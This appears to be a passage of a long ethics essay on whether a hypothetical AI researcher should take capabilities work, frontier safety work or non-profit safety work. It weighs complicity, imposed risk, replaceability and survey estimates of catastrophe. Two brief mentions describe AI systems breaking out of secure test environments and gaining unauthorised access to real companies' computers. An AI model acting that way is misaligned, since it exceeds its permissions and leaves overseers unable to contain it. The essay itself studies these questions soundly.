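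In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a larger survey of people who had published at top AI venues, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 72 percent of them favoured more or much more AI safety research. In earlier rounds, 49 percent (in 2016) and 69 percent (in 2022) thought society should prioritise safety research "more" or "much more", according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. Only about 10 percent of those invited to the latest survey responded, and researchers at frontier companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

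These answers are about what society should do. A person can want more firefighters without believing that she ought to become one. Safety accounted for 4 percent of the 2024 papers covered in *Whose Safety?*, so most of those who wanted more safety research were probably working on something else.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked about responsibility more directly in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of 4,260 researchers conducted in June and July 2024 with a response rate of 7.6 percent. Two thirds would hold the creators of an AI system responsible for the effects it has in practice. This gives the contribution ground only uncertain support. Respondents may have been thinking of other people, since 77 percent of them worked in universities or research organisations. Holding people responsible could also mean making them compensate for harm afterwards, rather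 than requiring them to prevent it. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, so many probably had more ordinary harms in mind.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for how people use it. The British public would divide the responsibility differently. When YouGov asked who was most responsible when AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during testing, 56 percent chose the company that built the system and 14 percent chose the individual researchers or engineers. But a company can act only through the people who work for it, so its employees may owe something even if the company owes more.

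### Who owes what

The four grounds apply to different people and require different things of them:

| Ground | Who has the duty | What they owe | Can they pay it in money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | People able to do safety research | Skilled labour | Only if the money buys labour as good as theirs |
| Contribution | People who helped create the risk | Repair | Partly |
| Benefit | People who profit from the risk | Money | Yes |
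| Profession | Experts on whom the public relies | Candour | No |

The dentist owes nothing on any of these grounds, unless she holds AI shares. Ines, a hypothetical safety researcher at a university, has never helped build a frontier model and owns no equity. She already meets her duty of capacity by doing her job, and she also has a professional duty to be candid about what she finds. If she discovered that a model was dangerous and kept quiet, giving half her salary to charity wouldn't make up for it.

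Tom, the retired engineer with $20 million in shares, is in almost the opposite position. He trained frontier models for years, but his skills are now out of date and he no longer knows what the company is doing. He owes money because he profited from that work, and he also has a duty to help repair the harm he contributed to. He can pay other people to do most of the repair, as a driver can pay someone to clean up spilled oil, although nobody yet knows how to remove the risk from AI. But if only he remembers how a particular safeguard failed, he has to explain it himself.

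Dana could also try to meet her duty of capacity by giving money. The $800,000 she could give away each year from offer A would pay four researchers at the salary in offer C. That would be an adequate substitute only if the non-profit could find suitable people who weren't already doing equally useful work.

Her choice of job will also affect what she owes later. Suppose she has never worked on a frontier model and owns no AI shares. If she takes C, she will have only the duties Ines has. If she takes A, she will begin to contribute to the risk and profit from it, and so acquire duties like Tom's. Even in offer B, safety research at the frontier company, part of her pay may come from the risk. The duties that come with A make earning to give less generous than it appears. If $300,000 of her annual pay in A were profit from endangering other people, the first $300,000 of her donations would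 pay what she owed them, and only the other $500,000 would count towards her duty of beneficence.

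## Ruling out work that is wrong to do

Dana needs to know whether she may take offer A before she asks what she would owe after taking it. If capabilities work breaches a moral constraint, no salary or donation can justify it. The constraint most likely to apply is one against exposing other people to danger without their consent.

### Imposed risk

Suppose a stranger offers a man $1,000,000 to switch on a device that has a 1 percent chance of killing his neighbour. He switches it on, and the neighbour is unharmed. The man has still wronged his neighbour, and giving the money away wouldn't put that right. He didn't ask his neighbour, who might have accepted the risk for a share of the million.

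The case against offer A has the same structure:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, unless they have good reason to accept the risk.
2. Companies that develop frontier AI expose everyone to such a risk.
3. People who do capabilities work for these companies knowingly contribute to it.
4. It is wrong to contribute knowingly to a wrong of this kind.

Much depends on how large the risk is. If Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is right to put it above 10 percent within a decade, we are all in a worse position than the neighbour. Many other researchers worry far more about ordinary harms. Someone who has studied the evidence and honestly concluded that the danger is negligible doesn't knowingly impose it. That excuse isn't available to someone who has avoided looking at the evidence, or to Dana, who thinks a catastrophe is possible.

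Suppose Dana's work raises the chance that everyone dies by one in a billion. About eight billion people face that extra risk, so the expected number of deaths is eight. Dana might reply that everyone imposes risks on other people. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and hardly anyone concludes that driving is wrong. Her work is probably less dangerous to each person than crossing a busy road. But if a company added a chemical to the world's drinking water with the same chance of killing everyone, few people would excuse it because the risk to each drinker was tiny.

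Driving is acceptable for reasons that don't easily apply to AI work. Most pedestrians also use cars or buses, the law limits how fast people drive, and insurers compensate the injured, but nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. Speeding is a closer comparison. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a philosopher discussed below, describes a motorway outside Washington where everyone drives too fast, and where a driver who slowed down alone would make the road slightly more dangerous. Some people defend careful AI companies in this way, arguing that if they stopped, reckless ones would take the lead. This might justify keeping pace with other companies, but it is harder to see how it justifies getting ahead of them. It is also harder to apply to Dana, who hasn't joined an AI company yet.

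The people put at risk by advanced AI might also benefit from it. If it cured most diseases, it would save many of them. Similarly, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, even if the operation might kill her. But the surgeon has to ask a patient who is awake, and shouldn't operate today if the patient can safely wait a year for a much safer operation. Most people can wait for AI, since about 60 million die each year, a little under 1 percent of everyone alive. Even if AI would end all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than would die waiting, if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Not all of them would gain from the delay, since a dying woman might reasonably prefer to gamble.

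Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk and joined Anthropic in November 2025, thinks benefits such as better medicine don't currently justify building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks this is probably true even for someone entirely selfish. In his view, the only serious justification is that somebody else will build it anyway.

Dana might say instead that her part is too small and too remote to matter. Thousands of people work on a frontier model, executives decide whether to release it, and a catastrophe might come from a later model built by people she has never met. These facts probably reduce her responsibility. But every other employee could say much the same, and if that excused them all, nobody would be responsible for what the company does. Philosophers who write about complicity try to avoid that result.

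### Complicity

Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 men in 1,000 planes killed tens of thousands of civilians. Just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each man could truthfully say that he had made no difference. Kutz still holds them accountable. As *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes him, "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate in the wrong". Each airman should therefore regret the raid and examine his part in it, in a way that someone at home in Iowa that night need not, even though he isn't thereby guilty of homicide.

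If the company acts wrongly by building frontier AI, Kutz's principle applies to Dana in offer A, because she would deliberately join it to advance its main project. But the principle may also apply to her in offer B, and even to people who buy the company's shares. She needs a principle that distinguishes someone who trains larger models from someone who tests them for danger.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. On their account, a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knows that she is contributing, whether or not she shares the wrongdoer's aims. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives their formula for how much blame she deserves:

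blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness measures the seriousness of the wrong a person contributes to. Responsibility depends on whether she acts voluntarily and knows what she is doing. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility, so she deserves no blame. Contribution includes how close the person's act is to the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether she helped to make the plan or only followed it. Shared purpose measures how far she has adopted the wrongdoer's aims.

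The most precise part of contribution is centrality. One lists the ways in which the wrong could happen, weights each by its probability, and finds the proportion in which the person's act is necessary:

centrality = probability of the ways that require her act ÷ probability of all the ways

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, and Dana's work would be necessary for it in cases with a combined probability of 0.01 percent. Her centrality is then 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. It would be even lower if someone else would have done the same work.

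Here is how someone might score her two offers at the frontier company, using a scale from 0 to 1 and assuming that the company is doing wrong:

| Factor | Offer A | Offer B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness | 1 | 1 | Everyone might die |
| Responsibility | 0.8 | 0.8 | She chooses freely, but isn't certain that the company is doing wrong |
| Contribution | 0.01 | 0.002 | She follows other people's plans in both, but adds more to capabilities in A |
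| Shared purpose | 0.3 | 0.05 | In A her job is to build more powerful AI |
| Blame | 0.248 | 0.0416 | |

Almost all the blame in A comes from shared purpose, which seems excessive. Nobody at the company wants a catastrophe, and Dana would share its aim of building powerful AI. If only a wish to endanger people should count, shared purpose is zero in both jobs. The scores then fall to 0.008 for A and 0.0016 for B, so A is still five times as blameworthy. The inputs are guesses, so only the ranking is of much use, and even that could change if Dana's safety research turned out mainly to make the company's products easier to sell.

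A high score wouldn't prove that Dana must refuse. Lepora and Goodin were thinking partly of aid agencies, which sometimes have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. They hold that this can be the lesser evil, but that the agency should admit it is contributing to a wrong and not plead its good intentions. *Complicity and torture* (2017), a commentary on the book, finds it persuasive that complicity can sometimes be right. But the agency has a justification because it can't reach the hungry any other way. Dana has two other offers, so she would have to show that at A she could do some great good that she couldn't do at B or C.

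### George the chemist and MacAskill's replies

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is deeply opposed to chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If he refuses, someone else will take the job and do it with far more zeal. A utilitarian would apparently tell him to accept. Williams argued that George's commitments give him a strong reason to refuse, even though his refusal will lead to more weapons.

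MacAskill, who retells the case, is willing to grant that Williams is right about George. But he thinks it is often better to take a well-paid "morally controversial" job and donate the money than to donate from a harmless job that pays less. His examples include jobs in the petrochemical and arms industries. He doesn't defend "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing, and he doesn't make clear whether a legal job that might help to kill everyone would count as one.

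MacAskill answers the objection that controversial jobs harm people with the example of Sophie, who becomes a petrochemical engineer in order to donate. Many people want her job, so if she refused it, the company would hire another engineer, who would probably cause at least as much pollution. Nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill thinks that even the people most threatened by climate change would ask her to accept the job if they understood the situation.

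This reply doesn't cover jobs in which a worker changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat will harm different poor people from those her replacement would have harmed. MacAskill answers that she foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. If she does less harm than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to end a war, knowing that some civilians will die. The bombing can be right if its benefit far exceeds the harm, but not if it kills 100 civilians to save 101.

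Both answers are weaker in Dana's case. The company chose her, and as 80,000 Hours points out, that is a reason to think she would do the work better than the next candidate. In capabilities work, that could easily mean doing more harm. Dana can also do safety research or look for a well-paid job outside AI, whereas the pilot has no safer way to end the war.

MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks anyone who objects to harmful jobs has to explain why Schindler acted well. Part of the explanation is that Schindler deliberately ran his factories inefficiently. Dana could hardly train models badly for $1,000,000 a year without deceiving her employer, and she probably wouldn't keep the job for long.

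On integrity, MacAskill argues that most people who consider controversial jobs are unlike George, because many students have not yet formed deep moral commitments and other people have commitments that rest on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may be disgusted by petrochemical companies because their employees usually damage the climate, and not notice that she could protect it better by joining one and donating her pay. Friedrich Engels hated his job in the family firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity than he would have by refusing to work for capitalists.

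That is a good answer for people who want there to be less of something in the world, but not for people who are committed to not doing the thing themselves. A doctor who refuses to give lethal injections to prisoners hasn't made a mistake just because another doctor will give them. George seems to have the same kind of commitment. If Dana has it about building dangerous AI, she has a strong reason to turn down A. But other researchers may not share her commitment, so her reason doesn't establish that capabilities work is wrong for everyone.

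Even if MacAskill's replies succeeded completely, they wouldn't show that A is permissible. He says he is asking what people have most altruistic reason to do, not what they are obligated to do.

### Working for an organisation that does net harm

A simpler principle, that nobody should work for an organisation that does more harm than good, would rule out both A and B. It is false as a strict rule, because a safety inspector at a mine that ought to close may still save lives by working there. It is more plausible as a presumption, because most employees help an organisation do more of whatever it already does. The presumption against working there is strong in A, where Dana would do the company's main work, and weaker in B, where her job would be to make that work safer.

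Carlsmith considered the principle when he joined Anthropic. He thought the company did more good than harm in expectation, even though it helped speed up the race, mainly because companies at the frontier are unusually well placed to study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support good regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that one would also have to imagine what the company's staff would be doing instead. He was less confident than he wanted to be.

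But he didn't treat the question as decisive. He knew people concerned about safety who worked at institutions he thought much more likely to be harmful, and they seemed to him to be doing good and acting permissibly. So even if he was wrong about Anthropic, it might still be right for him to work there, as long as his own work did good.

Carlsmith took this view even though he put the probability that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of them try. He therefore accepted something close to the first two premises of the argument from imposed risk, but denied that every employee acts wrongly.

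His answer is more helpful for B than for A. He relied on his intuitions about people he knew, many of whom worked on safety, and a critic might suspect that friendship influenced him. His own job was helping to design the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. None of this shows that someone who makes the models more powerful can set aside whether the company does net harm.

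Others think all work at frontier companies is irresponsible, including safety research. They argue that the companies use this research to improve their products, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that a respected safety team makes it easier to justify building larger models. No company knows how to control systems far more intelligent than people, and these critics think one more safety researcher is unlikely to change that. If they are right, there is little moral difference between B and A.

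This criticism is fair for some safety posts but hard to extend to all of them. Someone has to prevent thieves from stealing dangerous models, and 80,000 Hours guesses that this work is useful however irresponsible the company is. Someone who discovers and publishes evidence that a model deceives its users also helps people outside the company. If these employees left, the models would still exist, and fewer people would be protecting or examining them. The critics could reply that the companies would then have to slow down, but that is far from obvious.

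### Condemning people who take these jobs

Even if a job is wrong to take, it doesn't follow that others should condemn whoever takes it. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) asked members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, not to criticise one another for taking safety jobs at AI companies unless the person wanted feedback. Outsiders rarely know someone's reasons for accepting a job, people dislike unsolicited advice, and nobody knows which approach to safety will work.

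Most of the replies were critical, some sharply. One commenter, Larks, pointed out that nobody waits for a drunk driver to ask for feedback. Another, levin, argued that a person acting in good faith needs to know if others think her work is harmful, and compared the proposal to a norm against questioning employees of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in a fraud four months earlier. Habryka wrote that most of a person's effect on the world probably comes from her career, so her choice of career should affect her standing in the movement. He also warned that a company can call a job "AI safety" when the work mainly makes it money.

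The critics are right that people should be able to raise the subject uninvited. Eevee agreed in the comments that one may tell a safety researcher that her work could do accidental harm, and objected mainly to dismissing her as someone who isn't serious about safety. That distinction is reasonable. A friend who asks Dana what her research will be used for gives her a chance to answer or to change her mind, which someone who calls her a sellout at a party does not. Blame also requires more than a wrong act, because a person may have weighed the evidence carefully and still reached the wrong conclusion.

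### The 80,000 Hours rule

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against jobs if one of their main effects would be to speed up the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. It considers the rule reasonable while nobody knows how to build such systems safely. The rule clearly covers training larger models and designing better ones. 80,000 Hours also advises against sales, fundraising, marketing and most other jobs that help a frontier company succeed, unless people have great trust in the company's leadership.

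It allows exceptions because faster progress can sometimes reduce risk. An unusually responsible company might keep less cautious ones from taking the lead. Slower progress now might also lead to a sudden jump later, because computing power would keep accumulating and developers could then use it all at once. And some work does little to speed up the field. In 2024, 80,000 Hours put fine-tuning and other work done after a model's initial training in this category. Less of that work qualifies now, because companies have since used reinforcement learning after the initial training to make models much better at reasoning.

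The guide still contained the rule in September 2026, but it had not been substantially updated since August 2024. A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells employees of frontier companies that they have rare influence that may soon disappear. It mentions OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments in response. The page advises people on how to use a job at a frontier company, but it neither repeats nor withdraws the rule about which jobs to take.

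Experts disagreed when 80,000 Hours first reviewed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. It put the question to 22 people for *Anonymous advice*, which informed the 2023 version of the guide, and 11 answered. Three opposed taking such jobs, with few exceptions, and one advised scepticism by default. Three thought it depended on the job and the precautions a person took. The other four were more open to it.

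They disagreed partly about how much one person adds. One of the more open experts noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so another researcher would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. An opponent replied, in effect, that a few of the best researchers account for much of the progress. People good enough to receive offers like Dana's are more likely to be among those few.

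They also disagreed about the value of time. One opponent imagined that humanity would survive for only five years after inventing AI as capable as people, and that some safety problem would take ten years to solve with such AI or twenty without it. At a steady rate, researchers could do half the work in those last five years but would need ten years beforehand for the other half, so anyone who brought the invention closer would be using up time they needed. The expert who counted NeurIPS authors doubted that an earlier arrival would reduce safety much, and cared more about getting worried people into good positions before the critical period. Another expected some capabilities work to make new safety research possible, but added that a lot of current safety research doesn't depend on more capable models.

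The survey is small and old, and half of those invited didn't reply. It also contains little about constraints, because nearly all the experts discussed whether capabilities work would do more good than harm. Only one explicitly appealed to duties as well as consequences, and that expert thought it unacceptable to publish advances in capabilities or do anything else that draws more people into the race.

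The 80,000 Hours rule is likewise about effects, but it gives Dana a workable way to apply the argument from imposed risk. Offer C doesn't conflict with the rule, and neither does B, provided that her research mainly reduces the danger and the company doesn't move her to other work. Offer A does conflict with it. Since she believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, she would need good evidence, beyond a recruiter's assurances, that this company makes one less likely by building faster. Without that evidence, it would be wrong for her to take A, whatever she planned to do with the money.

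## Estimating the difference one person's choice makes

Dana has to estimate the difference her choice would make in order to choose between offers B and C, or to find out whether her work in offer A could make a catastrophe less likely. That difference depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much one researcher can change that likelihood, and what other people would do if she turned the job down.

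### How likely a catastrophe is

In the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the 25th percentile of their answers at 1 percent and the 75th at 25 percent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

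These researchers answered in December 2024, and AI has progressed for nearly two years since then. Some prominent people have become more alarmed in that time. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The Forecasting Research Institute put a narrower question to a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives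 their median answers:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both groups gave a figure of 10 percent, but for different events. The AI Impacts question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The panel's question included catastrophes that leave nine tenths of humanity alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and that a probability of extinction means little without a time period. Other surveys are even harder to use. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic.

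Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* faulted the 2023 AI Impacts survey for tilting towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method on the ground that four different wordings produced similar medians, three of 5 percent and one of 10. Still, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the wording. Even consistent answers wouldn't show that AI researchers forecast well.

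Some experts reject these forecasts. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who objects that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily produce a virus capable of killing everyone. He argues that even with a design, the manufacturer must get the sequence of steps, the temperature and the environment right. If that were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too.

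The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but he thinks a self-sustaining process is very different. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but can't get them to sustain one another.

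If Klainerman is right, the fastest routes to catastrophe are closed for now. People could still use weaker systems to build weapons, though Xing gives good reasons to think this would be hard. Khlaaf is right that nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting to see, but people can test some of the claims behind it. In the posts that Nolan reported, Samuel Marks of Anthropic mentioned models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. That is evidence that developers can't fully control their models, but only weak evidence about extinction.

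Dana won't learn much about the risk by asking a chatbot. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Nine tenths of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while nine tenths of the researchers who answered in 2023 gave answers between 0 and 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published surveys, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

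Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, recently called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but admitted that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times). Dana could reasonably use 10 percent too, if she also checks what would follow if the true figure were 1 percent or 25 percent.

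### Expected lives per safety researcher

Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10 percent, and that 2,000 safety researchers will together lower it to 9 percent over their careers. Both the size of the field and the size of the reduction are assumptions. On average, each researcher lowers the risk by

0.01 ÷ 2,000 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives each researcher saves is

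0.000005 × 8,000,000,000 = 40,000.

This is an enormous number for one career, even though any given researcher will almost certainly save nobody. Whether such high stakes increase what morality can demand of a researcher is a separate question.

The answer also changes a great deal with the inputs. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest:

| Change to the example | Expected lives per researcher |
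|---|---|
| No change | 40,000 |
| It takes 10,000 researchers to achieve the same reduction | 8,000 |
| They lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points | 4,000 |
| There is only a 1 in 100 chance that their work has any effect | 400 |
| The catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity | 4,000 |
| Extinction would also prevent the lives of 80 billion future people | 440,000 |

The initial risk matters because it limits how much research can remove. For example, research can't take a full percentage point off a risk of half a percent. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk, each researcher saves an expected 4,000 lives when the risk is 1 percent and 100,000 when it is 25 percent.

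But the fraction of the risk that researchers can remove probably depends on why the risk is high. Technical safety work does the most good when the danger is serious but solvable. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he considers the death of everyone on the planet the most likely outcome. Someone who agrees with him because she thinks the technical problem is almost impossible to solve in time should expect one more technical researcher to achieve very little.

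Even if Dana knew all these inputs, she would need to estimate her marginal share, not the average, because the 2,000 researchers already in the field will do most of their work whether or not she joins them. Her marginal share is the further reduction that one more researcher would bring about. It is probably smaller than the average, since early arrivals tend to take the best projects and later ones have to work on less promising ideas or compete for the same managers.

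How much smaller the marginal share is depends on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody knows. If the total reduction grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the marginal share is half the average, or 20,000 expected lives. If it grows with the logarithm, so that each doubling of the field adds the same amount, the marginal share is the average divided by the natural logarithm of 2,000, or about 40,000 ÷ 7.6 = 5,300 expected lives.

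Dana's share might still exceed the average. A few researchers often produce most of a field's important results, and several employers evidently think she is unusually good. An additional person can also help a small field by completing a team that couldn't otherwise do its work.

### Whether faster progress would save lives

The example assumes that safety research does good. People who write about AI careers usually also assume that speeding up AI does harm, but many researchers would disagree. AI Impacts asked its respondents what pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

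Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to want it sooner. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, claims in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder.

The same arithmetic applies to this view. Suppose again, generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of the world's 60 million deaths a year from the day it arrived, and that 10,000 capabilities researchers together bring that day forward by a year. Each of them brings it forward by about 53 minutes and saves 6,000 lives. Suppose also that each raises the chance of extinction by one in a million. That is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so each researcher's work results in a net loss of 2,000. If each raises the chance by only half as much, the expected loss falls to 4,000 lives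 and the work saves 2,000 on balance.

Two people could therefore agree about everything except whether the added risk is one in a million or one in two million, and reach opposite conclusions about offer A. No survey or experiment can distinguish between risks that small.

Still, the example is biased towards speed. It assumes that AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, which it is very unlikely to do. It also leaves out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from waiting a year for better medicine. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. An advocate of speed can accept this and still argue that the benefits justify the added risk.

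Safety research can also backfire, if companies use the results to build more powerful models sooner. Suppose that Dana gives a project a 60 percent chance of lowering the extinction risk by 5 in a million and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is

(0.6 × 5) − (0.4 × 5) = 1 in a million,

which is worth 8,000 lives rather than 40,000. She is still more likely to help than to harm, but her doubt about the direction has cost the project four fifths of its expected value.

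### What happens if Dana turns the job down

Dana can't credit herself with all the work she would do in a job, just as the surgeon can't if the hospital could have hired someone almost as good. On the simple analysis of replaceability, which MacAskill applies to charity workers, a person's impact is her own output minus that of the next candidate. If Dana's safety research in offer C would be worth 1.0, in arbitrary units, and the next candidate's would be worth 0.8, then by this analysis she adds 0.2.

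But if Dana takes the job, the next candidate will do something else instead. In the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, criticises the simple analysis for considering only the first replacement. Whoever replaces Dana gives up some other job, which a third person may fill, and so on. The thesis develops a "Sophisticated Analysis" that follows each step in this chain.

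If the next candidate would otherwise do other safety work worth 0.5, the chained calculation looks like this:

| | If Dana takes C | If Dana turns C down |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the job at the non-profit | 1.0 (by Dana) | 0.8 (by the next candidate) |
| The next candidate's other safety work | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Dana now adds 0.7 rather than 0.2. By taking the job, she leaves the candidate free to do something else useful.

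A longer chain can lower the figure again. If the next candidate moved to C, a third researcher might take the candidate's old job, do work worth 0.4 there, and give up other safety work worth 0.2. Dana's impact would then be

(1.0 − 0.8) + (0.5 − 0.4) + 0.2 = 0.5.

The chain ends when it reaches a job that stays empty or a person who would otherwise do no safety work. But if the next candidate would otherwise train frontier models, Dana might push him back into that work by taking C, and she could end up adding less than 0.2.

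All these figures assume that Dana herself would do no safety work if she turned C down. If she would take offer B instead, and B would add 0.6 by the same method, choosing C gains only 0.1.

Replaceability is also easy to confuse with diminishing returns. The marginal share measures how much good one more researcher does, while the chain shows how much research the field gains when Dana joins. She needs both to estimate the difference she makes. If a typical new researcher contributes one unit of output and saves an expected 20,000 lives, her 0.7 units save an expected 14,000. The simple analysis would have given 4,000.

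### Why 80,000 Hours gives replaceability less weight

80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its main ideas when it started, and sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is close to zero. It later retracted that suggestion in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, where it apologised for the simple version of the argument and worried that this version had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs.

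One reason for the retreat is that employers often can't find a suitable substitute at the same salary. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the non-profit would leave Dana's job empty, in which case she would add the full 1.0. Her expected impact rises from 0.7 to

(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 1.0) = 0.79.

The next candidate may also be much worse than the person who gets the offer, so the gap between 1.0 and 0.8 is an assumption that Dana ought to check. The chain of moves makes the final effect hard to predict. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. If you can't get such evidence, it recommends giving more weight to whether the organisation does important work, whether the job suits you and what you would learn there.

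It also objects when people ignore the harm they would do in a job, or dismiss the good they would do at a non-profit, because someone else would do it anyway. Replaceability only makes a person's true impact smaller than it looks. If half of a great harm would have happened without her, she is still responsible for the other half, which is itself a great harm.

In the thesis, Todd acknowledged that there might be moral constraints, but held that a job's consequences are often large enough to outweigh them. The organisation's later article gives constraints more weight. For example, most moral theories other than consequentialism forbid you to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. The article adds that even consequentialists should worry about damaging their character or reputation, or encouraging other people to take harmful jobs.

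### Replaceability in capabilities work

The same method applies to offer A, except that more output may be worse. Suppose Dana would contribute 1.0 units of capabilities progress and the next candidate would contribute 0.9. Suppose also that if Dana took the job, the candidate would go to a rival company and contribute 0.7 there. Total progress would then be 1.7 units, compared with 0.9 if Dana declined, so taking the job would add 0.8 units, rather than the 0.1 given by the simple analysis.

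Dana could easily miss the larger figure because she sees only the job she was offered. The company can replace her, but it may have to hire someone away from another company, which then has to replace that person. Somewhere along the chain, a company may hire a weaker researcher or nobody.

Economists would describe this as a change in the supply of labour. Christiano (2013), in *Replaceability*, includes effects on the job market among the things a person should consider. In a simple model of such a market, an additional researcher pushes pay down slightly, so companies hire a few more people while some others leave for different work. The net addition to the workforce is

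demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity).

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which companies cut their hiring when pay rises by 1 percent, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of people able and willing to do the work grows. If demand elasticity is 1 and supply elasticity is 0.25, each person who joins adds 0.8 of a researcher. If supply elasticity is instead 4, because many capable people would switch jobs for a little more money, each person who joins adds only 0.2.

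The supply of people at the top of this field is probably not very elastic. A company can train a competent engineer fairly quickly, but it can't quickly produce people with years of experience in training frontier models, and it wouldn't offer $1,000,000 a year if it had a queue of equally good candidates. So Dana has reason to think her refusal would slow the work at least a little. A new graduate with hundreds of equally qualified rivals has much less reason to think so.

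More researchers don't always mean proportionally more progress, though. If a company has plenty of computing power but too few people who can design good experiments, Dana removes a bottleneck. If it has more good ideas than it has machines to test them on, she mostly competes with her colleagues for machine time. Klainerman expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the major improvements in AI that need new ideas. If so, a very good researcher could greatly affect how fast the field moves, but the danger that most worries Jacob Coxon would also be further off. If AI systems take over most of the research instead, that danger is closer and each human researcher adds less to it.

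### "If I don't, someone else will"

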